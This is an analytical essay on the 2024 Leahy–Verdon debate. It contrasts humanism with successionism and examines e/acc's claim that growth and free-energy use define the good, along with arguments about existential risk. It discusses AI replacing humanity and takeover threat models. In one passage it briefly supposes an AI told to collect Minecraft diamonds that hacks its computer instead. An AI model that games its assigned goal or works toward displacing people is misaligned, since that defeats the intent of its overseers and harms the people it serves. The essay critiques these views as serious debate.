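# Humanism versus successionism in Connor Leahy's 2024 debate with Beff Jezos

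## The 2024 debate and the two positions it set apart

Humanism and successionism disagree about whether human survival matters in itself or only because humans carry forward something else, such as intelligence or growth. "Humanism" here means the view that the survival and flourishing of human beings matter in themselves, though the word has older meanings in Renaissance scholarship and secular ethics. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial intelligence (AI) to replace humanity as the bearer of intelligence.

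Connor Leahy, a prominent critic of the race to build very powerful AI, pressed this question on Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, in a three-hour debate. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) released it on 3 February 2024 as *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*. "Doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. "E/acc" is short for effective accelerationism, the movement Verdon co-founded in 2022, which favours the fastest possible technological growth, including in AI.

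Leahy is a German-American researcher who, at the time of the debate, ran Conjecture, an AI safety company he had founded. He had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, one of the first successful communities for open-source language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. He led Conjecture until 2026 and then appeared in Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy* as US director of the campaign group ControlAI.

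Verdon is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum machine learning at Google's research laboratory X. In 2022 he co-founded Extropic, a company that designs AI chips based on thermodynamic principles. He wrote anonymously as Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, until Forbes identified him in December 2023, two months before the debate came out.

The moderator hardly intervened in the three-hour debate. For most of the first two hours Leahy asked the questions and Verdon answered them, so the recording contains much more about Verdon's values than about Leahy's, which makes Leahy's position harder to quote.

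### Valuing humans for themselves, or for what they do

The disagreement is easiest to state using the distinction in ethics between terminal and instrumental value. People value something terminally when they value it for its own sake, and instrumentally when they value it only because it leads to something else, as most people value money for what it buys.

Two people, Anna and Ben, might both want humanity to survive the next thousand years, but for different reasons. Anna wants it because humans build machines, and she would like the universe to contain more and better machines. Ben wants it whatever humans build, even if they build nothing. As long as machines need people to design, power and repair them, Anna and Ben will agree on nearly every practical matter, including paying to deflect an asteroid and funding hospitals. If machines learn to do all the designing and repairing themselves,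 Ben's reason will still hold, but Anna's will be gone. Unless she finds another, she can watch humans disappear without regret.

Nothing the humanist and the successionist did earlier would have distinguished them. Telling them apart requires describing a world where the machines flourish and the humans do not, and asking whether anything has gone wrong in it. This is a large part of why Leahy spent so much of the debate on far-fetched cases, which annoyed some listeners who had come for an argument about AI.

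Real people's reasons are usually more mixed than Anna's. Someone may want humanity to survive both for its own sake and because humans are useful, which raises the question of how much they would still care if humans stopped being useful. Other positions are also possible. For example, a person could hold that humans matter in themselves and that some artificial minds would matter just as much.

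Whether someone is a successionist also depends on what they value, not on what they expect. The term includes people who would welcome AI replacing humanity but think it technically impossible, and excludes those who dread the replacement but think it will probably happen.

### How the debate reached the question

Leahy opened by asking whether there was any technology that should be banned. They spent about fifteen minutes on this, and Verdon eventually conceded that there might be. They then discussed leaded petrol, which sold well for decades while its fumes poisoned people, until governments banned it.

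About half an hour into the recording, Leahy moved to a far more extreme case, in which somebody finds a way to trigger false vacuum collapse. In this hypothetical event, space falls to a lower energy state, and the change destroys everything in its path. People who survived the harm from leaded petrol could notice it and ban the product, but a vacuum collapse would leave nobody to respond. Verdon raised the possibility of dangerous aliens, in which case holding technology back could be fatal.

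Up to this point, human survival had come up only as a limit on technology, one that most people would accept. An accelerationist who valued humans purely as builders could accept it too, since a vacuum collapse would end growth along with everything else. The example therefore can't distinguish Anna's position from Ben's.

At about 39 minutes, in a chapter that MLST titled "Optimizing for growth vs value", Leahy began asking what growth is for. He named happiness and friendship among the things he cared about, and he objected to equating growth with the good. They then spent ten minutes on the is-ought gap, the philosopher David Hume's point that facts alone do not settle what should be done. This part of the debate raised the question of whether humans matter in themselves, because saying what growth is for means deciding whether it is for people.

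The next chapter, titled "AI", lasts only about five minutes. Leahy and Jezos then discussed war and global competition, which led to open-source weapons. Leahy asked whether the blueprints of the F-16, an American fighter jet, should be open to everybody, and then whether an AI able to design an F-16 should be. The two men went on to discuss whether technology favours attackers or defenders. About an hour and a half in, they returned to morality and argued for fifteen minutes, partly over what e/acc is trying to maximise.

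Leahy then had to say what he would do himself, and the two discussed institutions and regulation for about 36 minutes, by far the longest chapter. Verdon warned against over-legislation and centralised control, while Leahy argued for regulating a technology that changes so fast. They reached a chapter on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, only in the last half hour.

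The three chapters on value add up to about 38 minutes out of more than two and a half hours, hardly more than institutions took up alone. It would be wrong, then, to describe the event as a debate about humanism and successionism from beginning to end. Most of it concerned what to ban, whom to trust with power and how much risk to run, and two people with identical values could quarrel over all of that. The deeper division shows up in two stretches, at 39 minutes and again at 89. (In the video version the same passages come about five minutes later, going by the times that MLST gives for it.)

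A companion episode, MLST's *Connor Leahy* (2024), came out on 21 April with interviews from the day of the debate. In it Leahy spends about ten minutes on entropy, life and morality, including Hume's guillotine (the is-ought gap) and his picture of life as a process that "rides entropy". Verdon has a reputation for drawing philosophy out of thermodynamics, but Leahy also seems quite comfortable describing life in terms of physics. He objects to using such a description to conclude what anyone should want. The podcast's hosts took neither side, calling both e/acc and the belief that AI agents pose an existential risk "quite extreme".

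### Leahy's words and other people's labels

"I want humans to win" would summarize Leahy's side well, but he is not known to have said it, in the debate or afterwards. There is also no confirmed case of him using "humanism" or "successionism" for the two sides. Even the phrase "growth vs value" is a chapter title that the podcast's producers may have chosen.

The best evidence of how Leahy talks about humanity's future comes from interviews he gave later. One is Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), dated 22 November. Leahy defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any intellectual task a human could do on a computer, at least as well. When the host asked whether humanity should ever build it, Leahy replied that the choice was not his to make and that humanity, or democracy, should decide. "I don't know what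 the best future for humanity is," he said. He wanted a vote and respect for his human rights, and he thought it close to evil for anyone to force a preferred future on everybody else by building AGI first.

This claim is about who has the right to choose, and it is more modest than wanting one species to prevail. It does presuppose that the people who would choose matter. A successionist could still accept the procedure if the vote favored succession.

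Leahy used the verb "to win" in June 2025, when he spoke to Nate Hagens in The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025). He asked listeners to imagine a more intelligent species on Earth that wanted humanity's resources, and said, "I expect the more intelligent one wins." The nearest thing to the slogan in his own words is therefore a prediction that humans would lose. When Hagens suggested that a smarter system might also be wiser and kinder, Leahy agreed that this was "totally possible", but added that nobody knows how to make a computer wise. He evidently does not object to greater intelligence as such.

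By 2026, in the Modern CTO interview, Leahy was also describing AI systems as a threat on the level of "full human replacement", and he feared replacement as well as extinction. This remark is the most directly relevant to successionism, because a successionist would accept the replacement that Leahy considers a disaster.

These remarks fit humanism much better than anything else, but they don't quite prove that Leahy values humans for their own sake. Anna would also fear extinction as long as she needed builders, and she would also want a say in the matter. The stronger evidence is in the debate itself, where Leahy refused to treat growth as a substitute for the good and named happiness and friendship among the things he valued.

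The word "successionism" comes from other writers. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025) about ideologies that present the replacement of humanity by AI as some combination of "desirable, heroic, or inevitable". Successionists see AI as humanity's "rightful successor", according to an episode description for The Gray Area, a Vox podcast. Kulveit's definition is slightly broader because it covers not only people who make this moral claim for AI but also those who have merely talked themselves into feeling calm about something they think they cannot stop.

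Vox journalist Sigal Samuel tied the label to Verdon's movement in *The people who want AI to replace humanity*. She wrote that the arrival of e/acc had amplified the successionist vision, and described its aim as building advanced AI as fast as possible, "even at the expense of humanity".

Leahy's own terms distinguish accelerationists more sharply from people who want AI to replace humanity. In *The Compendium*, an introduction to AI risk for general readers, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues sorted the people racing towards AGI into five groups, which Leahy described in the Future of Life Institute interview. Utopists believe they can use AGI to create a perfect society, big technology companies want power, and opportunists follow the money. Accelerationists, in his account, are more or less libertarians who think technology is morally good, so all of it should be built. He gave the name "zealots"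 to a smaller group who "want humanity to be replaced by AI", either because they think AI is superior or because they think humanity deserves to die.

"Zealot" is a narrower term than "successionist", which also covers someone who would merely find the replacement of humans acceptable. Leahy's categories allow for someone who wants technology to grow as fast as possible without wanting humans to be replaced, though he said that the groups overlap. The zealots he named in that answer were Google's co-founder Larry Page and the AI researchers Rich Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber. He did not mention Verdon.

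## Leahy's case that growth is not the same as what is good

Leahy's case against growth as the measure of the good, pieced together from his questions and Verdon's replies, comes to four steps:

1. E/acc takes growth, or the use of free energy, as its measure of what is good. Free energy is the energy in a system that is available to do work.
2. Pursuing such a measure without limit will eventually come at the expense of human welfare.
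3. Anyone who still holds to the measure at that point must accept human extinction if extinction scores higher.
4. Anyone who refuses to accept it values something besides growth, and should name it.

None of this implies that growth is bad. Leahy can agree that growth has made people richer and healthier, as long as he holds that growth was worth having for those benefits.

### What e/acc measures

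The evidence for the first step comes mainly from what Verdon wrote and said outside the debate. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the July 2022 text that gave the movement its theory, he described life as matter that has organised itself to extract energy from its surroundings. He treated evolution, intelligence and capitalism as versions of the same process. He wrote that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe", which favours civilisations that are better at finding and using free energy.

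He gave a shorter version in a December 2023 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Guillaume Verdon*. He said the process of adaptation that produced humanity "is good and we should keep it going", and called this the core thesis. He also recommended climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their energy use. A type one civilisation uses as much power as the Sun delivers to the Earth, type two uses the Sun's whole output, and type three uses a galaxy's. The day after the debate came out, in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), he spoke of measuring progress by the "scope and scale of civilization".

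Using up free energy usually goes together with enlarging a civilisation, but a forest fire uses up a lot of free energy without enlarging one. Verdon moved between these two measures. Early in the *Notes* he wrote of matter converting free energy into entropy, which is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless for work. Later he wrote of converting it into "utility". If utility means usefulness to people, e/acc already values something besides growth. Mostly, though, he used the word for whatever helps an organism, a company or a civilisation maintain itself and grow, so the value is still growth.

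The first step is a fair reading of Verdon's theory, though perhaps not of everything he cares about. He has described the text as notes for himself, and the movement's published goals include human flourishing.

### The physics behind the measure

Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that arrangements of matter which are better at acquiring free energy and giving off heat are "exponentially more likely". He was drawing on the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which the physicist Gavin Crooks set out in *The Entropy Production Fluctuation Theorem and the Nonequilibrium Work Relation* (1999). The theorem compares a process with the same process run backwards, such as the compression of a gas with its expansion:

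P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(entropy produced / k)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, used as a unit of entropy at the scale of molecules, and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If a process produces 10 k of entropy, the ratio is e to the power 10, so the molecules are about 22,000 times as likely to go through the process forwards as in reverse. At 20 k, the ratio is about 485 million. One joule of heat passing from a hot cup of tea into a cool room produces more than 10 billion billion k, which is why nobody has seen tea reheat itself from the air. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) explains that the reverse of a microscopic process is always possible but not necessarily likely.

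The equation has no term for whether a process is worth having. A wound healing and a tumour spreading both produce entropy, and both are overwhelmingly more likely than their exact reversals. Knowing the precise ratio of those likelihoods for each process would not tell someone which one to hope for.

The theorem is also too weak a forecast for Verdon's argument, because it compares a process only with its own reverse, not with other things that might have happened instead. Suppose process A produces 10 k of entropy and process B produces 5 k. A is then about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, and B about 148 times as likely as its own, but A is not necessarily more likely than B. A might occur once in a billion trials and its reverse once in 22 trillion, while B occurs in half of all trials. Similarly, a sheet of paper would release far more heat by burning than by lying in a drawer,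 yet it may stay there for a century because nothing sets it alight.

Verdon uses the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation to get from the theorem to the claim that the universe favours growing civilisations. According to this theory, matter with an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb and give off more of that energy, and life may have begun this way. The theory is more speculative than the theorem, but Leahy's argument doesn't depend on its being false, because Verdon would still need a reason to call the result good even if England were right.

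### Friendship and the is-ought gap

Verdon also said in the interview that the laws of physics make the future likely to be "better and grander". A theory about energy use might support "grander", but it can't support "better" unless one assumes that using more energy is better. He again moved from fact to value when he said that people have a kind of responsibility to extend life beyond the Earth "because that's the process that brought us here."

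This is the is-ought gap. The argument needs another premise to get from "the universe tends towards more growth" to "people should promote growth", something like "whatever the universe tends towards is good". Hardly anyone believes that in general. A reader who commented beneath the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. The doctor may be right about what happens to the nutrients, but he would still be wrong to refuse her treatment.

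According to one listener's notes, which paraphrase a chaotic conversation, Leahy said in the debate that he cared about puppies, happiness and friendship. Verdon asked why he liked friendship and suggested that evolution had hard-coded it into humans. Leahy replied that Verdon was mixing up "is" and "ought".

The listener thought this was unfair, and taken alone Verdon's remark does seem innocent, since evolution probably is a large part of why people like having friends and it's no fallacy to say so. But the two men were arguing about whether anything besides growth is good, so the remark only helps Verdon if it means that friendship matters because it helped people survive and reproduce. That is a claim about value, and the history of a desire doesn't establish it. Evolution also explains sexual desire by its role in producing children, yet a couple using contraception have not misunderstood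 what they want. If an evolutionary origin did reduce friendship to a tool, it would presumably do the same to Verdon's enthusiasm for growth, which also comes from an evolved brain.

Some supporters of e/acc give a different answer, that it is pointless to fight the universe because you will lose. This is at least a practical reason. But entropy will rise whether or not there are people in the future, so both futures are consistent with thermodynamics. Verdon believes that optimism makes a growing civilisation more likely. If he is right, people have some choice about whether civilisation grows, and they need a reason to choose growth other than that it is coming anyway.

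### Pushing the measure to its limit

The second step, that growth and human welfare diverge, is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it their target. Energy use has been a decent guide to welfare so far because people have used much of the energy for heating, food and hospitals.

Imagine a society with 100 units of energy a year, where each unit spent on building power plants adds a tenth of a unit to next year's supply. If it spends 20 units on plants and 80 on its people, it will have 102 units next year. If it spends 90 on plants, it will have 109, and if it spends all 100 on plants, it will have 110. While the plants need human workers, a planner who wants only the fastest growth has to keep those workers alive and reasonably well. Once machines can run the plants, that planner's best choice is to spend nothing on people.

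Investing now may be an excellent policy if it leaves more for people later, but this defense of the planner treats growth as a means. At some point the planner has to stop reinvesting and let people have the energy, which a planner who cares only about growth would never do.

Goodhart's law applies only when someone uses growth as a stand-in for something else. If Verdon values growth because it helps people, he should drop the measure where growth stops helping them. If he values growth for its own sake, as Anna values machines, he has to accept the third step. Some thinkers do accept it, and Nick Land came up in the debate in this context. Land is the British philosopher whose view of capitalism as a form of intelligence Verdon cited in the *Notes*.

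Leahy returned to false vacuum collapse to try to find out which kind of person Verdon was. About an hour and a half into the debate, Verdon said that e/acc was about maximising free energy, not entropy. Leahy asked whether e/acc should then want to collapse the false vacuum, which would release an enormous amount of energy.

Taken literally, Verdon's formula would favour leaving coal in the ground, since burning it uses up free energy. He presumably meant maximising the rate at which free energy is used, as his writings suggest. A vacuum collapse might do extremely well by that standard. But free energy is energy available for work, and after a collapse there would be nobody and nothing left to do work with it. Leahy's question is therefore a good objection to e/acc if its goal is to use up energy, but not if its goal is for civilisation to grow, since a collapse would end growth.

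Some listeners still thought the question was in bad faith, because a fair opponent assumes that people would make sensible exceptions to the values they state. A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought that Leahy had debated very poorly overall but defended him on this point. Verdon had based his values on a law of physics, and the exponent in the Crooks theorem contains the entropy produced, with no terms for reasonable exceptions. If that law determines what is good, Verdon can't set it aside whenever the result is unpleasant.

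This is a good reply to Verdon, though it proves less than it may appear to. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone should maximise anything, so it can't imply that they should do so without exceptions. But the comment does show that Verdon has to choose. He can make exceptions, in which case his values come from the same place as everybody else's, or he can claim the backing of physics and accept the vacuum collapse.

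### Does every value look monstrous at the limit?

The listener who took notes on the debate had a broader objection, that Leahy got Verdon to state a goal and then pushed it to an absurd extreme, which anyone can do to any goal. By the same reasoning, if Leahy likes puppies and friendship, he presumably wants a world where nobody grows food because everyone is cuddling puppies. If he wants to stop AI progress, he should welcome human extinction, since that would stop it. The listener also suspected that Leahy had kept his own values vague so that nobody could do this to him.

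Another commenter answered that stopping AI is an instrumental goal for Leahy. He wants it because he wants people to live, so he has no reason to pursue it by killing them. According to the commenter, Verdon had presented growth as a terminal value, as what "good" means, so he had no deeper value by which to decide when to stop pursuing it.

The reply works for AI progress but not for the puppies. Leahy appears to value friendship for its own sake, and a world that sacrificed everything else to friendship would be strange and probably short of food. He avoids this problem because he has several terminal values. He named happiness as well as friendship, and somebody who cares about both will not give up all of one for a little more of the other. A person with only one terminal value, whether growth, friendship or pleasure, has no other value to limit its pursuit. Philosophers have long made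 this complaint about the kind of utilitarianism that counts only pleasure, which seems to recommend filling the universe with whatever feels pleasure using the fewest resources.

The listener is therefore right that the technique is not specific to e/acc, since it works against anybody who claims to have a single measure of the good. Verdon can escape it by having more than one, and by one account of the debate he briefly conceded that growth and free energy were not his only terminal values. That is a respectable position, and also the one the fourth step requires. But he can then no longer claim that what people should value follows from thermodynamics, because the Crooks theorem contains only one quantity to maximise and the other values must have come from somewhere else.

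### Why Leahy asked "if X, then Y?"

Leahy later explained on Twitter why he had spent so much time on hypotheticals. He said his opponents often hear the question "if X were true, would you accept Y?" as a claim that X is true, and start arguing against it. He asks the question to find out whether X is a crux, a belief that would change a person's view if they changed their mind about it.

His example was whether developers should release artificial general intelligence as open source. He would first ask whether his opponent would oppose the release if the technology were dangerous. Some people he had debated said no, even in principle. Discussing how dangerous it was with them was useless, because no answer would change what they wanted to do. If the opponent said yes, they could go on to discuss the danger and might make progress.

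The listener who complained about the puppies thought that Leahy had used this method to assume his conclusion. The listener argued that everyone agrees people shouldn't build something that will destroy the world, and that Leahy needed to show that AI would do so. The complaint is logically mistaken, because a conditional question doesn't assert its condition, but it is fairer as a criticism of the debate. Leahy spent so long establishing what would follow if technology were very dangerous that he left little time to argue that AI is. After two hours of hearing the danger assumed, an audience may think that somebody has demonstrated it. Leahy admitted that the method can use up the available time if an opponent takes 20 minutes to answer a yes-or-no question.

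The complaint is much weaker against the argument about growth, because Leahy can learn what Verdon values without showing that a vacuum collapse is possible or that machines will ever run the power plants.

### What Leahy puts in place of growth

In the debate, Leahy told Verdon that he cared less about AGI than about the "stewardship of technology", and that he would have worried about nuclear weapons had he been born 50 years earlier. But people look after a technology for somebody's sake, so stewardship is a means. Happiness and friendship are better candidates for the ends he values.

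MLST lists among the companion episode's topics Leahy's insistence on separating the epistemological, decision-theoretic and aesthetic aspects of morality. Epistemology deals with what people can know, decision theory with how to act given one's beliefs and aims, and aesthetics with what people find beautiful or appealing. If Leahy uses the words in roughly these senses, thermodynamics can help people understand how the world works and judge which plans will succeed, but which world would be worth living in is closer to an aesthetic question. This would explain how he can describe life as a process that "rides entropy" without concluding that anyone should produce more entropy.

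This view fits his later insistence that humanity should choose its own future, since no expert in physics could make that choice for everyone. It also limits what he can prove against Verdon. He can correct a mistake about the Crooks theorem, and he can show that someone who claims to care only about growth would be horrified if it meant losing everyone they know. But if the most basic values are partly a matter of what people find appealing, he has no similar way to correct someone who has thought it over and still prefers growth.

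## What Verdon says about humanity, and whether the dispute is about values or risk

It is hard to tell whether Verdon prefers growth to people, because he tends not to separate three claims: that intelligence should spread through the universe, that humans should share in its spread, and that humans need not survive it. Leahy could agree with the first two, and only the third makes someone a successionist.

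### What he has said since 2022

Verdon's first public definition of e/acc was about power. On 1 June 2022, a day after the movement got its name, he tweeted that e/acc is what happens when machine-learning engineers tire of "technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be the gatekeepers of AI. In the same tweet, which Know Your Meme reproduces, he added, "Help unleash the beast, or get out of the way."

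Verdon turned to the subject of humanity six weeks later, when he and a co-founder who writes as bayeslord published the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". A substrate is whatever a mind runs on, such as brain tissue or perhaps silicon. They contrasted this with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to improve their own bodies and minds. Verdon counted himself among the movement's "post-humanists", who think intelligence will have to move to non-biological substrates to reach the stars.

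Having no allegiance to humanity isn't the same as wishing it harm, but someone without that allegiance needs another reason to object to human extinction. The two authors don't give one. They compared human-centred views of intelligence to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They also remarked that human intelligence would never have emerged if every ancestral species had feared evolutionary forks from itself. That offers little reassurance about human survival, because *Homo erectus*, probably one of those ancestors, is extinct.

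They did tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, because evolution would favour conscious ones. This reassurance would be unnecessary if only growth mattered, so even in 2022 Verdon seems to have given some weight to consciousness, though not specifically to human consciousness. Another of the movement's early posts lists goals that a humanist could accept, including a larger population and transport "so that humanity can spread beyond the earth".

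In March 2023 Verdon and bayeslord talked with the musician Grimes on Twitter. According to a transcript on diyhpl.us, *grimes v. e/acc*, Verdon said, "We want AIs that work for humans." When Grimes suggested slowing AI a little and improving human intelligence instead, he agreed that human augmentation was a massive opportunity, but added that "e/acc is substrate agnostic". He thought capitalism should determine how much to invest in each: "If it's less useful, you assign less."

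He was talking about how investors divide their money between technologies, not about who deserves to live. But if investors follow this rule, humans will share in the future only to the extent that improving them pays better than building machines, which is close to Anna's reason for keeping humans around. Grimes, not Verdon, said "I want to fight for humans". She told them that until she had children, she had thought it didn't matter if humans died.

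On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, Fridman asked Verdon whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans. Verdon replied that people would most likely augment themselves with AI and coexist with other AI that was not based on biology. "We may dilute ourselves," he said, since many workers might be AI. We can't infer from this prediction how he would feel if it turned out to be wrong.

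Fridman tried again with an argument from the researcher Dan Hendrycks, that natural selection favours AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction. Verdon replied that the market selects AIs that are useful to people, much as people turned wolves into dogs. He thought humans working with AI would be a powerful combination, and he wasn't sure AI alone would outcompete it. The comparison with dogs only works while people choose which AIs survive. If AI companies mostly sold to other AI companies, usefulness to people would no longer decide which companies survived.

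He also expected the world to converge on whatever arrangement of matter grows fastest. Since he considers this process good, his theory implies he should welcome the result even if humans turned out to be a handicap. But he spoke of a "responsibility to the future humans" who could live in a larger civilisation, and he said that both e/acc and its rival, effective altruism, wanted to "ensure humanity flourishes". (Effective altruists try to do the most good with the resources they have.) He also said "I am for death", but he meant that people and companies must eventually make way for new ones, and he wanted longer lifespans too.

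After the debate, Verdon continued to talk about who controls AI. Reason magazine interviewed him in December 2024 under the headline "Should We Have a 'Second Amendment for AI'?", a reference to the American right to own guns. A later interview, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, has a chapter titled "Doomers Power Centralization".

Verdon is close to being a successionist in the mild sense in his 2022 theory, because he gives no reason there to object if machines carry intelligence forward without people. But he doesn't call human extinction acceptable in the *Notes* or in the two 2023 conversations, and in those conversations he hopes for a future that includes people.

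### A moderate Verdon and a bold one

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took detailed notes on the debate and concluded that Verdon switched between a moderate position and a bold one, often going from one to the other and back within a few minutes. When he was moderate, Verdon discussed trade-offs, asked Leahy good questions and had a picture of the world not so different from Leahy's. When he was bold, he made much stronger claims, which Mowshowitz thought were false. This kind of switching is called a motte-and-bailey argument, in which a speaker retreats to a modest claim when challenged and returns to the bolder one once the challenge has passed.

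In Mowshowitz's account, the moderate Verdon briefly conceded that he had terminal values besides growth. If human life is one of them, Verdon isn't a successionist. But the other value might instead be consciousness, wherever it occurs, which would fit the *Notes* better.

The switching may have a more innocent explanation. Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that Beff began as a character who voiced Verdon's own thoughts, made "a bit more extreme". He also enjoyed leaving people unsure whether the movement was serious. Some of what he wrote in 2022 may therefore overstate what he believed. But he added that the two identities had since merged, so he can't easily attribute the bold claims to the character.

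Mowshowitz also described a third, abusive Verdon persona that appeared on Twitter but not in the debate. After the debate, Verdon accused Leahy of calling for violence. Mowshowitz rejected the accusation because, in context, Leahy had been explaining that societies need enforceable limits on competition.

### Why Verdon fears control more than competition

Verdon's answer to the charge that e/acc neglects people is that variety and free competition protect them. In the *Notes* he appealed to a theorem about natural selection by the statistician Ronald Fisher. In its simplest form, it gives the rise in a population's average fitness over one generation:

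rise in average fitness = variance in fitness / average fitness

Suppose half the companies in an industry grow by 10% a year while the other half shrink by 10%. Their average growth factor is 1, with a variance of 0.01. After a year the growing companies make up 55% of the industry, so the average has risen to 1.01. If the companies grow or shrink by 50% instead, the variance is 0.25 and the average rises to 1.25. If a regulator makes all the companies grow at the same rate, the average doesn't rise.

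Verdon concludes that governments should not suppress variety. But fitness in the theorem means only how fast something multiplies. The theorem helps explain why a varied economy adapts quickly, though quick adaptation is not always good for people, since cigarette companies adapt quickly too.

Verdon's argument about corruption is better. He used to work on quantum computers, which can spread each piece of information across many parts so that damage to one part doesn't destroy it. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that power over AI should be spread out for the same reason. He pointed to OpenAI, where he thought a couple of board members had just come close to wrecking the company. He thinks one of the biggest existential risks is that a few companies and a government might keep AI to themselves.

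He therefore distrusts many proposals made in the name of safety, which he called "the perfect cover for centralization of power". Someone who has achieved 99.99% safety can always ask for another nine, and for more surveillance to get it. He would rather make companies liable for the harm their AI does and let customers avoid unreliable products. He expected independent auditors to appear without a law requiring them, because customers would want proof that a product was reliable.

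Verdon's case is at its most humanist when he warns that if people centralise power too much, "humans do horrible things". Someone who cared only about growth would have less reason to mention this. He also opposes central control because centralised systems adapt slowly, a reason Anna could share.

Competition protects people from a tyrant better than it protects them from an accident. Ten rival laboratories are harder to take over than one, but an accident could start in any of them. If each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.6%.

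### Do they disagree about values or facts?

If Verdon wants to protect people, perhaps he and Leahy have much the same values and disagree only about what AI will do. The listener who complained about the puppies thought so, and therefore wanted Leahy to argue directly about the danger of AI. Liron Shapira, who has also debated Verdon, takes a similar view on his podcast, Doom Debates. He says e/acc's supporters think superintelligence is unlikely to disempower humanity, whereas he considers doom extremely likely.

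A commenter replied to the listener that Leahy had found "the crux of the whole disagreement". In the commenter's view, Verdon says growth is good and Leahy wants to add "not when it kills you!" But Anna could accept that addition too.

The listener thought the two men should have begun with their common ground, since they "both want humanity/life/something to proliferate in some capacity". That phrase groups together humanity, life and "something", which a humanist and a successionist would want to separate. Verdon described his dispute with effective altruists as one about values. He told Fridman they were arguing over "which loss function we should use", meaning the score for judging how civilisation is doing. In his view, effective altruists count pleasure and suffering, while he counts energy.

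Hypothetical cases can help show whether Leahy and Verdon disagree about values or risk. If Leahy became convinced that AI could never escape human control, he would lose much of his case for restricting it. For Verdon, the test is again a world where machines flourish without people. If he would stop AI from bringing that world about, he and Leahy disagree mainly about risk. The commenter complained that Nick Land had faced this question and accepted human extinction, but that Verdon "wouldn't even look".

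### Leahy's dice

Towards the end of the debate, Leahy made an argument that doesn't require any dispute over values. He said he couldn't predict which technology would go wrong, or when, but that if a civilisation keeps rolling dice with no plan to stop or to remove the bad faces, "eventually you roll death".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar point by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white, for beneficial technologies, or grey, for mixed ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One commenter's example was a deadly virus that shows its effects only after a long delay. It might be cheap to produce, but treating each victim would be expensive.

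Suppose that each new step in technology carries a 1% risk of ruin. The chance of surviving n steps is then:

P(survival) = 0.99ⁿ

A person who takes a 1% risk of death at each step has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. If 100 people each take that risk once, about one of them will die, but one person who takes it 100 times will probably die. Leahy called the world "non-ergodic" because a risk that looks small when averaged across many people is likely to ruin anyone who keeps taking it.

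The result depends on the risk staying at 1%. If it starts there and halves at every step, the risks add up to only 2%, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 98%. A civilisation can survive for a very long time even if the risk falls more slowly. Suppose it is 1% at the first step, half of 1% at the second, a third of 1% at the third, and so on. These risks add up without limit, so ruin is certain in the end, but the chance of surviving 100 steps is about 95%, and a million steps about 87%. Leahy could therefore be right that ruin comes eventually, but it could be too far off to worry about.

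The main question, then, is whether the risk falls fast enough. Leahy doubted that it would with today's institutions, though he allowed that better ones might handle powerful technology safely. He said that twice during the Cold War, only one person had stood in the way of a nuclear launch.

Verdon has some reasons to expect the risk to fall. He thinks that the market rewards reliable AI and that a growing civilisation can settle other planets. If two settlements each ran an independent 1% risk of destruction, the chance of losing both would be one in 10,000. Spreading out would help with asteroids, but perhaps not with a hostile AI that could travel between settlements.

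Slowing down alone would not answer the dice argument either. With a fixed risk of 1% per step, a civilisation that moves at half the speed survives about twice as long but still has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps. Delay improves that chance only if people use the time to make the next step safer.

When Leahy called for better policy and institutions, Verdon agreed that people should pursue them but said it was "far too early". Leahy asked when the right time would be, and Verdon said only that it wasn't now. The listener took Verdon's side, arguing that nobody proposes to keep taking the risk forever and that people can stop when they see trouble. One warning sign might be an AI that is told to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft but hacks its computer instead. The commenter compared waiting for trouble to ignoring a comet with a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in a century.

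Waiting can be sensible if a warning will come early enough to act on. The listener said what a warning might look like. By the listener's account, Verdon didn't, so it's hard to tell whether he thinks it is too early to act or that people should never act. Verdon also told Fridman that the future is too chaotic for anyone to estimate the probability of doom. If that is true, nobody can know that the probability is low or falling.

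One commenter suggested a better defence: technology has done more good than harm since the Industrial Revolution, and nobody has drawn a black ball yet. This record is evidence against a high risk. If each step carried a 5% risk of destruction, a civilisation would have about one chance in 28,000 of surviving 200 steps. But at 0.1% it would have an 82% chance, so a good record can't rule out a small risk. It also can't rule out a larger risk from a new kind of technology.

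Whether Verdon is a successionist matters to the dice argument if AI replaces humanity and civilisation continues to grow. Leahy would count that outcome as rolling death, but a successionist wouldn't, even if they agreed on its exact probability. Verdon's position makes no difference to most of the argument, since a nuclear war or an engineered plague could end growth too.

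## Cases that test the division, and the later argument over AI successors

Anna and Ben disagree about whether human survival matters in itself and whether the spread of intelligence does. Ben says yes to the first and no to the second, and Anna says the reverse, assuming the machines she likes are intelligent. A third person, Clara, might say yes to both, because she wants people to survive and minds of some kind to fill the galaxy. David says no to both because he cares only about happiness, whoever or whatever is happy.

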